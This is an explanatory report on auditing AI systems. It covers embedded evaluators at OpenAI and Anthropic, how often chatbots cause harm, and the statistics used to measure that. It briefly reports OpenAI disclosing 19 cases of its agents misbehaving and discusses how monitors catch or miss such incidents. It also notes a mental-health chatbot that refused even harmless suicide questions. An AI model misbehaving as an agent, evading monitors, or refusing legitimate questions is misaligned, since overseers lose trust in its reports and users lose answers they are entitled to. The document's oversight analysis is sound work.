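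OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. If it found a serious fault only in one of these models, the public wouldn't learn of it. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions to that committee. The committee could act on the fault, but if it chose not to, outsiders would have no way to judge that decision.

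Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will document its conditions using AEF-1, as it did for its August study.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI is also narrow, covering only one training run, the company's largest of its kind to date. But under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its approach as it learns more. This is a better way to narrow an audit than a fixed list of questions, because the company can limit how much it exposes without deciding in advance what the evaluator will look for.

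Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is hardly acting as an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it wouldn't be good evidence in a dispute between OpenAI and its critics.

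### Employees who help auditors

A company can retaliate against its own staff as well as against the auditor. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak and write that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. They say they worked within the company's norms and that employees no longer know what those norms allow. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

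The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI fired anyone for helping METR. But the firings could affect later audits whatever the reason for them. An employee who doesn't know why Korbak lost his job may decide it is safer to tell the next evaluator very little. The evaluator would then hear about fewer problems and might conclude that fewer existed.

The open letter's protection against retaliation covers only evaluators, so an auditor who relies on interviews should ask for a written promise that the company won't punish staff for answering truthfully, and for permission to hold some interviews without a manager present. The promise is hard to enforce, because a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone, but employees would at least know what the company has agreed not to do.

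### How independent the evaluators are

Both companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine, and METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments. But an unpaid evaluator may still need the company's permission for its next study, and losing privileged access could hurt staff who have built their careers on it.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its people are too close to the industry, and Anthropic can end its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. The specific minimums in the open letter cover ownership, business dealings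 and payment, but not friendships.

METR's November reports are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to tell the public that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, or that the company's models might have crossed a threshold. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

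Accenture's main business is advising other companies, including on how to use AI, so readers of its findings would want to know how much other work it does with Anthropic or Anthropic's customers.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

Companies keep secrets to protect the public and to stay ahead of rivals, and Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence combines the two. If faster AI development is dangerous, hiding methods that speed it up protects the public as well as the company's lead. But a company that cared only about its lead would make the same argument, so someone outside has to see the redacted material to judge.

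The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessors need independent judgement and can find flaws that a company's own staff missed. But it warns that repeating a company's tests exactly may be infeasible if doing so would reveal sensitive intellectual property, and that few organisations can do this work both rigorously and securely. These concerns favour giving deep access to a few trusted evaluators, since each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely.

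Apollo Research also argues for deep access, but because of the risks it wants to study. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model, and nobody can test that from a chat window. Apollo has a stake in the matter, but its argument is sound for the questions it describes.

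Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that, even with access, embedded evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

The main argument for having many outside evaluators is their independence. They choose their own questions and don't need a company's invitation, so the company can't shape their work by threatening to withdraw one. A larger group can also cover more languages, products and kinds of harm than a few specialist teams, and others can repeat its tests. If one member makes a mistake or grows too friendly with a company, the rest can correct for it. A handful of embedded evaluators who share offices and a social circle may have the same blind spots.

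Outside auditors can see a product's replies but not the decisions behind them, and a company can dismiss outsiders more easily than embedded evaluators. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a few evaluators with significant access to many auditors with more independence and less access. The open letter's signatories want embedded evaluation to add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

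The November agreements suggest they are right. OpenAI's first assessments concern how its models behave during training and inside the company, so none is likely to show whether ChatGPT reinforces delusions among the public. Outsiders with ordinary accounts might find, for example, that it does so in a fifth of their test conversations. An embedded evaluator could then ask how often it happens in real conversations. But the letter's fifth condition exempts customers' sensitive data, so even an evaluator with all the access the signatories want might have to rely on the company for the count.

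## Estimating how often a harm occurs

An auditor needs a rate to say how often a product harms people. The rate is the number of conversations, users or outputs with the harm divided by the total number that could have had it. Researchers call the true rate in the whole population the prevalence. Auditors can rarely count everything, so they estimate the prevalence from a sample and publish an interval to show how far off the estimate could be by chance.

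Suppose an auditor draws *n* conversations at random and finds the harm in a share *p* of them. The 95% interval is approximately:

- *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If many auditors repeated the same audit and each calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a rare harm, the precision depends almost entirely on how many cases the auditor finds. With *k* cases, the margin of error is about 2/√*k* of the estimate, or about 20% for 100 cases. With four cases, the margin is as large as the estimate, and the auditor should switch to an exact method.

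### Three million Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

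The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts behind this. In a sample of 20,000 images, 12,995 were sexualised and 101 of those appeared to show children. Grok had made about 4.6 million images, so each sampled image represented about 231 images. By the formula above, chance could move the estimated total of sexualised images by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on 101 cases, with an interval of about 19,000 to 28,000.

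These intervals cover only random sampling error. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more, and the Center's includes anyone in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center didn't look at the users' requests. The total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok generated from a text description, so it is not a count of victims.

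Other outsiders measured the same surge in different ways. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used one model to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexual images of women in nine days. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected images from the week in which the surge began. The researcher Genevieve Oh examined a single day and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

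| Source | Period | What counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Men, women or children in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
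| TechSpot, on Oh's analysis | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |

The shares range from 41% to 85%, although the Center's sampling error was less than one percentage point. The estimates don't contradict each other, since they cover different days and kinds of image. All of them leave out images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

Labelling adds another source of error. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the Center labelled the images with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are actually sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that are flagged. A classifier with this score might make no false flags but miss a tenth of the sexualised images, which would put the true total at about 3.3 million. It could also catch every sexualised image but be wrong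 in a tenth of its flags, which would put the total at about 2.7 million. That range is ten times as wide as the sampling interval. The Center checked by hand every image flagged as showing a child, which removes false positives but doesn't find children the model missed.

A sample can also contain less information than its size suggests. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, and a user who requests one bikini picture will probably request another. With an average of *m* images per user and a correlation of *r* between images by the same user, the margin of error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If *r* were 0.5, Bouchaud's margin would be about 30% wider than the simple formula gives, and wider still if a few users made most of the images. The same correction applies to a chatbot audit that samples several conversations from each user.

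### When a sample contains no failures

An auditor who finds no failures still can't report a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- for small *p*, *np* ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if an auditor finds no failures in *n* independent conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 600 clean conversations, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 0.5%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would then need about 47,000 conversations. Kirgis and colleagues' assistants copied messages by hand and collected 56 conversations. Even if all were clean, a sample of that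 size could only rule out rates above about 5%.

The conversations must also be independent. If an auditor runs ten simulated users 3,000 times each, the conversations may be good evidence about those ten users, but they cover only ten kinds of person. A chatbot that fails with a kind of person who makes up one in 20 users could pass the audit, because there is a 60% chance that none of the ten simulated users is of that kind.

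### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Nobody can read 30,000 conversations quickly, so auditors use a classifier, often a language model, to label them. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it leaves unflagged. Specificity matters more for rare harms, because even a tiny error rate among the harmless majority produces many false alarms.

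Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. Among 100,000 users, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Signs absent | 499 | 99,351 | 99,850 |
| Total | 634 | 99,366 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 0.63% of users, more than four times the true rate, and about four flags in five are false. An auditor who knows the error rates can work backwards. The flagged rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the rest of the population times (1 − specificity). Rearranging gives:

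- true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
- (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%

The formula gives the right rate only if the auditor knows the specificity almost exactly. The corrected rate would fall to 0.04% if the auditor assumed a specificity of 99.4%, and rise to 0.26% if the auditor assumed 99.6%. To measure the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, the auditor would need about 76,000 harmless conversations with trustworthy labels.

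It is usually better to have people read the flagged conversations. In the example, reviewers could read everything from the 634 flagged users and confirm 135 of them, then check a random 5,000 of the unflagged users. If they found no signs of planning in that sample, the rule of three would put the missed cases at no more than 0.06% of the unflagged group, or about 60 people. The true number would then lie between 135 and about 195 per 100,000. This range is much narrower than the formula's, and reviewers would read conversations from fewer than a tenth of the users. But outsiders seldom get permission to read conversations, and reviewers can make mistakes.

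### OpenAI's own rates

In October 2025, OpenAI reported signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15%, and possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These groups overlap, so adding the rates together would count some people more than once.

In a footnote, OpenAI compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It said it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates might change materially. But it did not publish its detection method's sensitivity or specificity, the sample size or an uncertainty interval, and it did not say whether it had corrected the rates for false alarms.

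The 0.15% figure leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose it was the raw share of users that a classifier flagged, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The corrected rate would be about 0.06%, which is about 450,000 of 800 million weekly users instead of 1.2 million. If OpenAI had already removed the false alarms but its classifier missed many indirect signs, the true number could be well above 1.2 million. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. Many people would be in distress in any of these cases, but the figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress.

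OpenAI also reported that its October update had reduced undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm in real use by an estimated 65%. It didn't give the rate before the update. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but at OpenAI's scale, very different numbers of people would still get bad answers.

An outsider who wanted to check the rates could ask OpenAI how many conversations it sampled, how many the classifier flagged, how many of those its clinicians reviewed, how many they confirmed, and how many unflagged conversations they read. If OpenAI reported these counts accurately, they would be enough to calculate an interval without access to the conversations.

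### Checking an automated judge against clinicians

When the harm is a bad reply, the classifier is usually an automated judge. Before relying on the judge, auditors should have experts grade some of the same conversations without seeing its scores. One of the most detailed examples is VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health.

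*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports the first attempt to compare the judge with clinicians. Fifteen clinicians graded 75 simulated conversations. An early version of the judge matched them only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on what it was scoring, and tended to be more lenient. The clinicians were also inconsistent with each other, so there was no reliable standard to compare the judge with.

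In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues revised the rubric, trained the clinicians and tried again with 90 new conversations. Three of the six clinicians independently rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human care. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

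The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and a judge based on GPT-4o agreed with their majority view at 0.81. A majority vote evens out individual differences and is easier to agree with, so the higher score doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

An overall agreement score can hide the errors that matter most to an auditor. The clinicians' majority gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm", and the four judges tested caught between 77% and 85% of them. The published counts also give a rough false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, which chose the worst rating in about 6% of the cases where a clinician had chosen one of the two better ones. That rate is tolerable when almost a quarter of the clinicians' ratings are "high potential for harm", as here, but if only one reply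 in 1,000 were harmful, nearly every flag would be false. The error rate would probably be lower on ordinary conversations, which are mostly easier to judge, but an auditor would have to measure it there.

Some of the disagreement came from the rubric. One failed item could drop a rating from best to worst, and when clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The judges were highly consistent when they graded the same conversations again, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, but they may have repeated the same mistakes.

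The simulated users were a weaker part of the study. Clinicians found their communication only somewhat realistic, and the openness they observed matched what the designers intended in just 37% of ratings. That mismatch matters because people who hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest test for a chatbot. A newer benchmark, *K-Bench* (2026), compares its simulated patients with real human–AI conversations, which is a better check than asking clinicians whether a patient seems believable. All the VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, and the researchers own shares in its parent company. Clinicians from elsewhere, with less training on the rubric, might agree less.

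### Safety tests and 20,000 real conversations

Even an accurate judge can only assess the conversations it is given. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran four published safety tests on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, and then examined 20,000 real conversations with it.

The four tests gave very different impressions of Ash. In one, 6% of Ash's responses to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs were harmful, compared with 17% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Two other tests were too easy to be useful, because every model scored close to 100%. The fourth measured how directly a model answers questions about suicide. Ash rarely answered even harmless questions, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate. Stamatis and colleagues accept that this could be either appropriate caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

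The researchers drew 10,000 real conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An automated judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash has a safety classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects such signs. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed, and confirmed signs of risk in 80 of them. In 77 of these, Ash had still offered crisis resources in its replies. In the other three, all about self-injury, the user received no crisis resources.

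Those three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged and 3.8% of the 80 that clinicians confirmed. None of these rates is the share of at-risk conversations in which Ash failed, because nobody knows exactly how many conversations involved risk.

To find out what the judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's labels. Six contained signs of risk. The judge had flagged all six, but it had also wrongly flagged five of the other 594 (a specificity of 99.2%), so almost half its flags in this sample were false. At that rate of risk, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations would have involved risk, and Ash's failure rate among them would be roughly 1.5%. This estimate depends on only six cases and could easily be off by a factor of two.

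This random sample is the best part of the study, and few audits of chatbots have anything like it. Ash offered crisis resources in all six conversations that called for them, and from this Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. They apply the rule of three correctly (3/600), but the result doesn't show how often Ash fails when crisis resources are needed, because the other 594 conversations didn't call for them. For the six that did, the exact version of the rule gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. The other evidence in the study makes such a high rate very unlikely, but the random sample can't rule it out.

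The 6% from the safety test and the 0.015% from real use measure different failures in different systems, so the gap between them doesn't show that tests exaggerate how often harm occurs. The test looked for harmful content from the bare model, without the safety classifier or banners, while the audit looked for missing crisis resources in the whole product. A fairer comparison would require running the test prompts through the full product and having the same judge look for harmful content in the real conversations.

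Real conversations revealed a case that test designers might not have imagined. One user had invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. Ash's safety classifier missed the later coded messages, but the chatbot recognised them and offered crisis resources. An auditor could turn cases like this into new test prompts.

The conversations came only from users who had agreed to share data for research, and these users may differ from those who declined. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The transcripts are private for good reason, but this means no outsider can check the clinicians' labels.

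### Failure rates on hard tests

OpenAI built its test of emotional reliance, like its mental health test, around cases its models were not yet handling well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 passed 51% of these cases and the October version passed 98%. Because of how the cases were chosen, the August version's 49% failure rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT encouraged dependence across all its conversations, or even across those with lonely users.

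To turn test results into a failure rate in real conversations, an auditor has to weight each kind of case by how common it is. These weights have to come from records of real use. Suppose a model fails in 50% of hard cases and 0.01% of the rest, and hard cases make up 0.1% of real conversations. The overall failure rate is then 0.05% + 0.01%, or 0.06%. If hard cases were ten times as common, the overall rate would be about 0.5% with the same test results.

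### Incidents without a denominator

Companies also disclose individual incidents. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Such reports are valuable because they prove that certain failures happen outside tests and describe how. But we can't calculate a rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out in the period. The rate would be about one case in 5,000 tasks if they had carried out 100,000, and about one in 5 million if they had carried out 100 million.

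The count is also incomplete, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and that the company classified as misbehaviour and chose to publish. A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as its agents become safer, and one that reports none may not be looking for them. Ranking companies by their published incidents would therefore penalise the most open ones.

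An auditor could ask how many tasks the agents carried out, what share of them the company monitored, and how often its monitors catch misbehaviour that testers plant on purpose. If the company has two ways of finding incidents, the auditor can also use the overlap between them to estimate the total. Suppose automated monitoring finds 12 incidents and staff report 10, with six on both lists. Monitoring caught six of the ten that staff reported, or 60%, so its 12 incidents suggest a total of about 20. The two lists together contain 16, which leaves about four undiscovered. This assumes that the two methods find incidents independently. In practice both will tend to find the most obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

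## Estimating what a system does to people

Even an exact count of harmful replies doesn't show how they affected users. A user may ignore bad advice, or may have already decided to do what the chatbot suggests. To estimate an effect, an auditor has to compare what happened to users with what would have happened to them without the product. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the auditor needs a comparison group that resembles the users in everything except their use of the product.

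Comparing heavy users with light users seldom reveals a product's effect, because people choose how much to use it. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's heavy users are lonely, compared with 20% of its light users. The chatbot might make people lonely, lonely people might seek it out, or something else, such as losing a job, might cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. Statistical adjustments for factors such as age and income remove only the differences that somebody measured. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) applied the standard non-experimental methods to data from their own experiment and got estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions, so an auditor can't assume that a correlation exaggerates the harm.

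### Three ways to find a comparator

A randomised trial assigns people to different versions of a product at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the versions or from chance. The estimated effect is one group's average outcome minus the other's.

Auditors often can't control what people use, but they can randomise an offer. Researchers call this an encouragement design. Suppose an auditor offers a random half of a chatbot's users money to stop using it for a month. Of those who get the offer, 60% stop, and 10% of the others stop anyway. At the end, the two halves differ in average loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations. The auditor can then calculate the effect on the people whom the offer persuaded:

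- effect of stopping = difference in outcome / difference in the share who stopped
- 0.05 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10 standard deviations

The 0.05 is the effect of making the offer, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. The 0.10 estimate assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by getting people to stop, which would be wrong if the money itself cheered them up.

Allcott and colleagues used an offer of this kind before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of the users $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Paying both groups made the study feel similar to everyone, though the extra $125 might still have lifted some people's mood. The six-week group scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety in the Facebook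 trial, and 0.041 better in the Instagram trial. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested.

In a natural experiment, who gets the product depends on something that the researchers don't control and that has little to do with the outcome. Facebook reached American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so economists could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got it with changes at colleges that were still waiting. They found that Facebook made students' mental health worse. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed then, so the effect could be quite different now. An auditor could use the same design if a company launched a chatbot's memory feature in one country months before another. This works only if outcomes in the two countries would otherwise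 have changed in the same way, so the auditor should check that they were changing in the same way before the launch.

### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

The largest trials of feed algorithms came from an agreement between Meta and 17 academics, who took no pay. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a research question only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and could not censor the findings.

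In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. They randomly assigned some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and left the rest with the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. They also used both platforms much less. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, gives the fall in time spent on Facebook as 21%. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' political attitudes or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

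A second trial removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which also had no detectable effect on polarisation but reduced participants' knowledge of the news. In a third, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). The share of content from such sources fell to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. They found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

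A finding of "no measurable effect" depends on how small an effect the trial could detect. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on American users in general. Estimates for the participants alone are more precise, but Eckles, a former Facebook employee, notes that even these had standard errors of 0.01 or more. Before seeing the results, he had predicted effects on survey answers of 0.02 or less. An estimate must be about two standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, so the trials would often have missed a real effect of the size he expected.

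Critics also questioned what the chronological feed was compared with. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its usual algorithm, meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used Facebook's shared-links data to show that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that the usual feed showed 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. They acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but did not report that the system had changed during the trial.

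The critique weakens the finding about exposure but probably doesn't reverse it. Even if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the trial, the usual feed without them would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also had no control group, so other events around the election could have affected their 24%. The trial's results on attitudes are harder to correct, since nobody knows how people would have responded to the ordinary algorithm. An auditor who runs a trial with a company should require it to log every change to the product during the trial, including changes to the control group's version.

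### Experiments on X without the company's help

Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to run a real-world experiment on its features, and they rarely get it (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). Three teams studied Twitter, now X, without the company's cooperation.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers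 feeling worse about that side (0.17). People said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the political tweets among the newest ones.

This is good evidence about what the algorithm selects and how people first react to it. But the researchers asked people to think about their political opponents right after each political tweet, which few people do while scrolling, and they didn't test whether the feelings lasted.

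Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, went further and changed the feed itself. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed as it loaded, and a language model identified political posts with at least four of eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. One experiment moved these posts down the feed, and a parallel one added more of them. Each had a control group with an unaltered feed, and 1,256 people completed the study. After a three-day baseline and a seven-day intervention, participants rated the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

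People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate has a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The similar-sized result in the opposite direction makes chance a less likely explanation. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and participants had agreed to use X only there.

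In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could change what people saw without an extension, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In summer 2023 they paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some had to switch from the feed they already used, so the researchers could separately estimate the effects of turning the algorithm on and off.

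Turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, participants were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the feed off had no comparable effect. This is probably because people who got the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists it promoted, and people who left it kept following the accounts they had already found, so posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study might also differ in how they react to political posts, and the researchers could check for differences only in the traits they had measured.

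### Why the results differ

As with the YouTube audits, much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. The teams also measured people's feelings at different times.

| Study | What changed | When researchers measured feelings | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Usual feed replaced by the newest posts | Weeks into a three-month trial | No significant change |
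| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less content from like-minded sources | After the election, during a three-month trial | No measurable change |
| Milli and colleagues | The algorithm's top ten tweets instead of the ten newest | Right after each tweet | 0.17 standard deviations worse |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts | During the week of changes and the day after | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
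| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned on or off | After seven weeks | No significant change |

The two studies that found worse feelings measured them soon after people saw the posts. Both also focused on hostile content, which Piccardi and colleagues targeted directly. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel each other out. On Facebook, for example, people saw more untrustworthy content but less uncivil content after the switch, and they spent less time on the platform.

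Whether a trial finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, opinions about current events changed, but party loyalty and affective polarisation did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

The direction of the switch may matter most for other audits. Gauthier and colleagues' null result from turning the algorithm off agrees with Meta's. If they had tested only the effect of turning it off, they might have concluded that X's algorithm had no effect on political opinions. An auditor who pays regular chatbot users to stop for a month could make the same mistake, because beliefs or habits that the chatbot helped form may persist after people stop using it. It would be better to recruit people who don't yet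 use the product and randomise who gets access first.

### How many people a trial needs

The required sample depends on the smallest effect that the auditor wants to be able to detect. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With *n* people in each of two groups and an effect of *d* standard deviations, the calculation is:

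- standard error of the difference = √(2/*n*)
- *d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)
- *n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16/*d*²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, in standard errors. The 0.84 is how many standard errors beyond that threshold the true effect must be for the estimate to clear it 80% of the time. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the auditor needs 16/0.0025, or 6,400, people per group. An effect of that size would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

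| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 220 | The average psychological intervention in a review that Allcott and colleagues cite |
| 0.12 | 1,100 | Change in opinions after turning on X's algorithm |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | Change in mood after deactivating Facebook |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | The largest effect on survey answers that Eckles predicted for Meta's trials |

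Real trials often need more people than this. If a fifth of participants drop out, the auditor has to recruit 8,000 per group instead of 6,400. If only half the people who get an offer accept it, and nobody else changes their behaviour, the average effect of the offer is half as large, so the auditor needs 25,600 per group.

Measuring the outcome before the trial as well as after it reduces the required sample, because the analysis can then remove differences that existed from the start. The required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two measurements. With a correlation of 0.8, 6,400 people per group become about 2,300. This helped Gauthier and colleagues, who had only about 600 people per group to test the effect of turning the algorithm on. By the simple rule, groups of that size can reliably detect an effect of 0.16. The width of their published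 interval implies that adjusting for what they knew about participants beforehand reduced this to about 0.12, which is the effect they found.

A small trial can produce a statistically significant result, but its estimate is then likely to be too large, because only an estimate inflated by chance would have crossed the significance threshold. Auditors should look at the whole confidence interval before repeating the point estimate.

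### Trials of chatbots and coding tools

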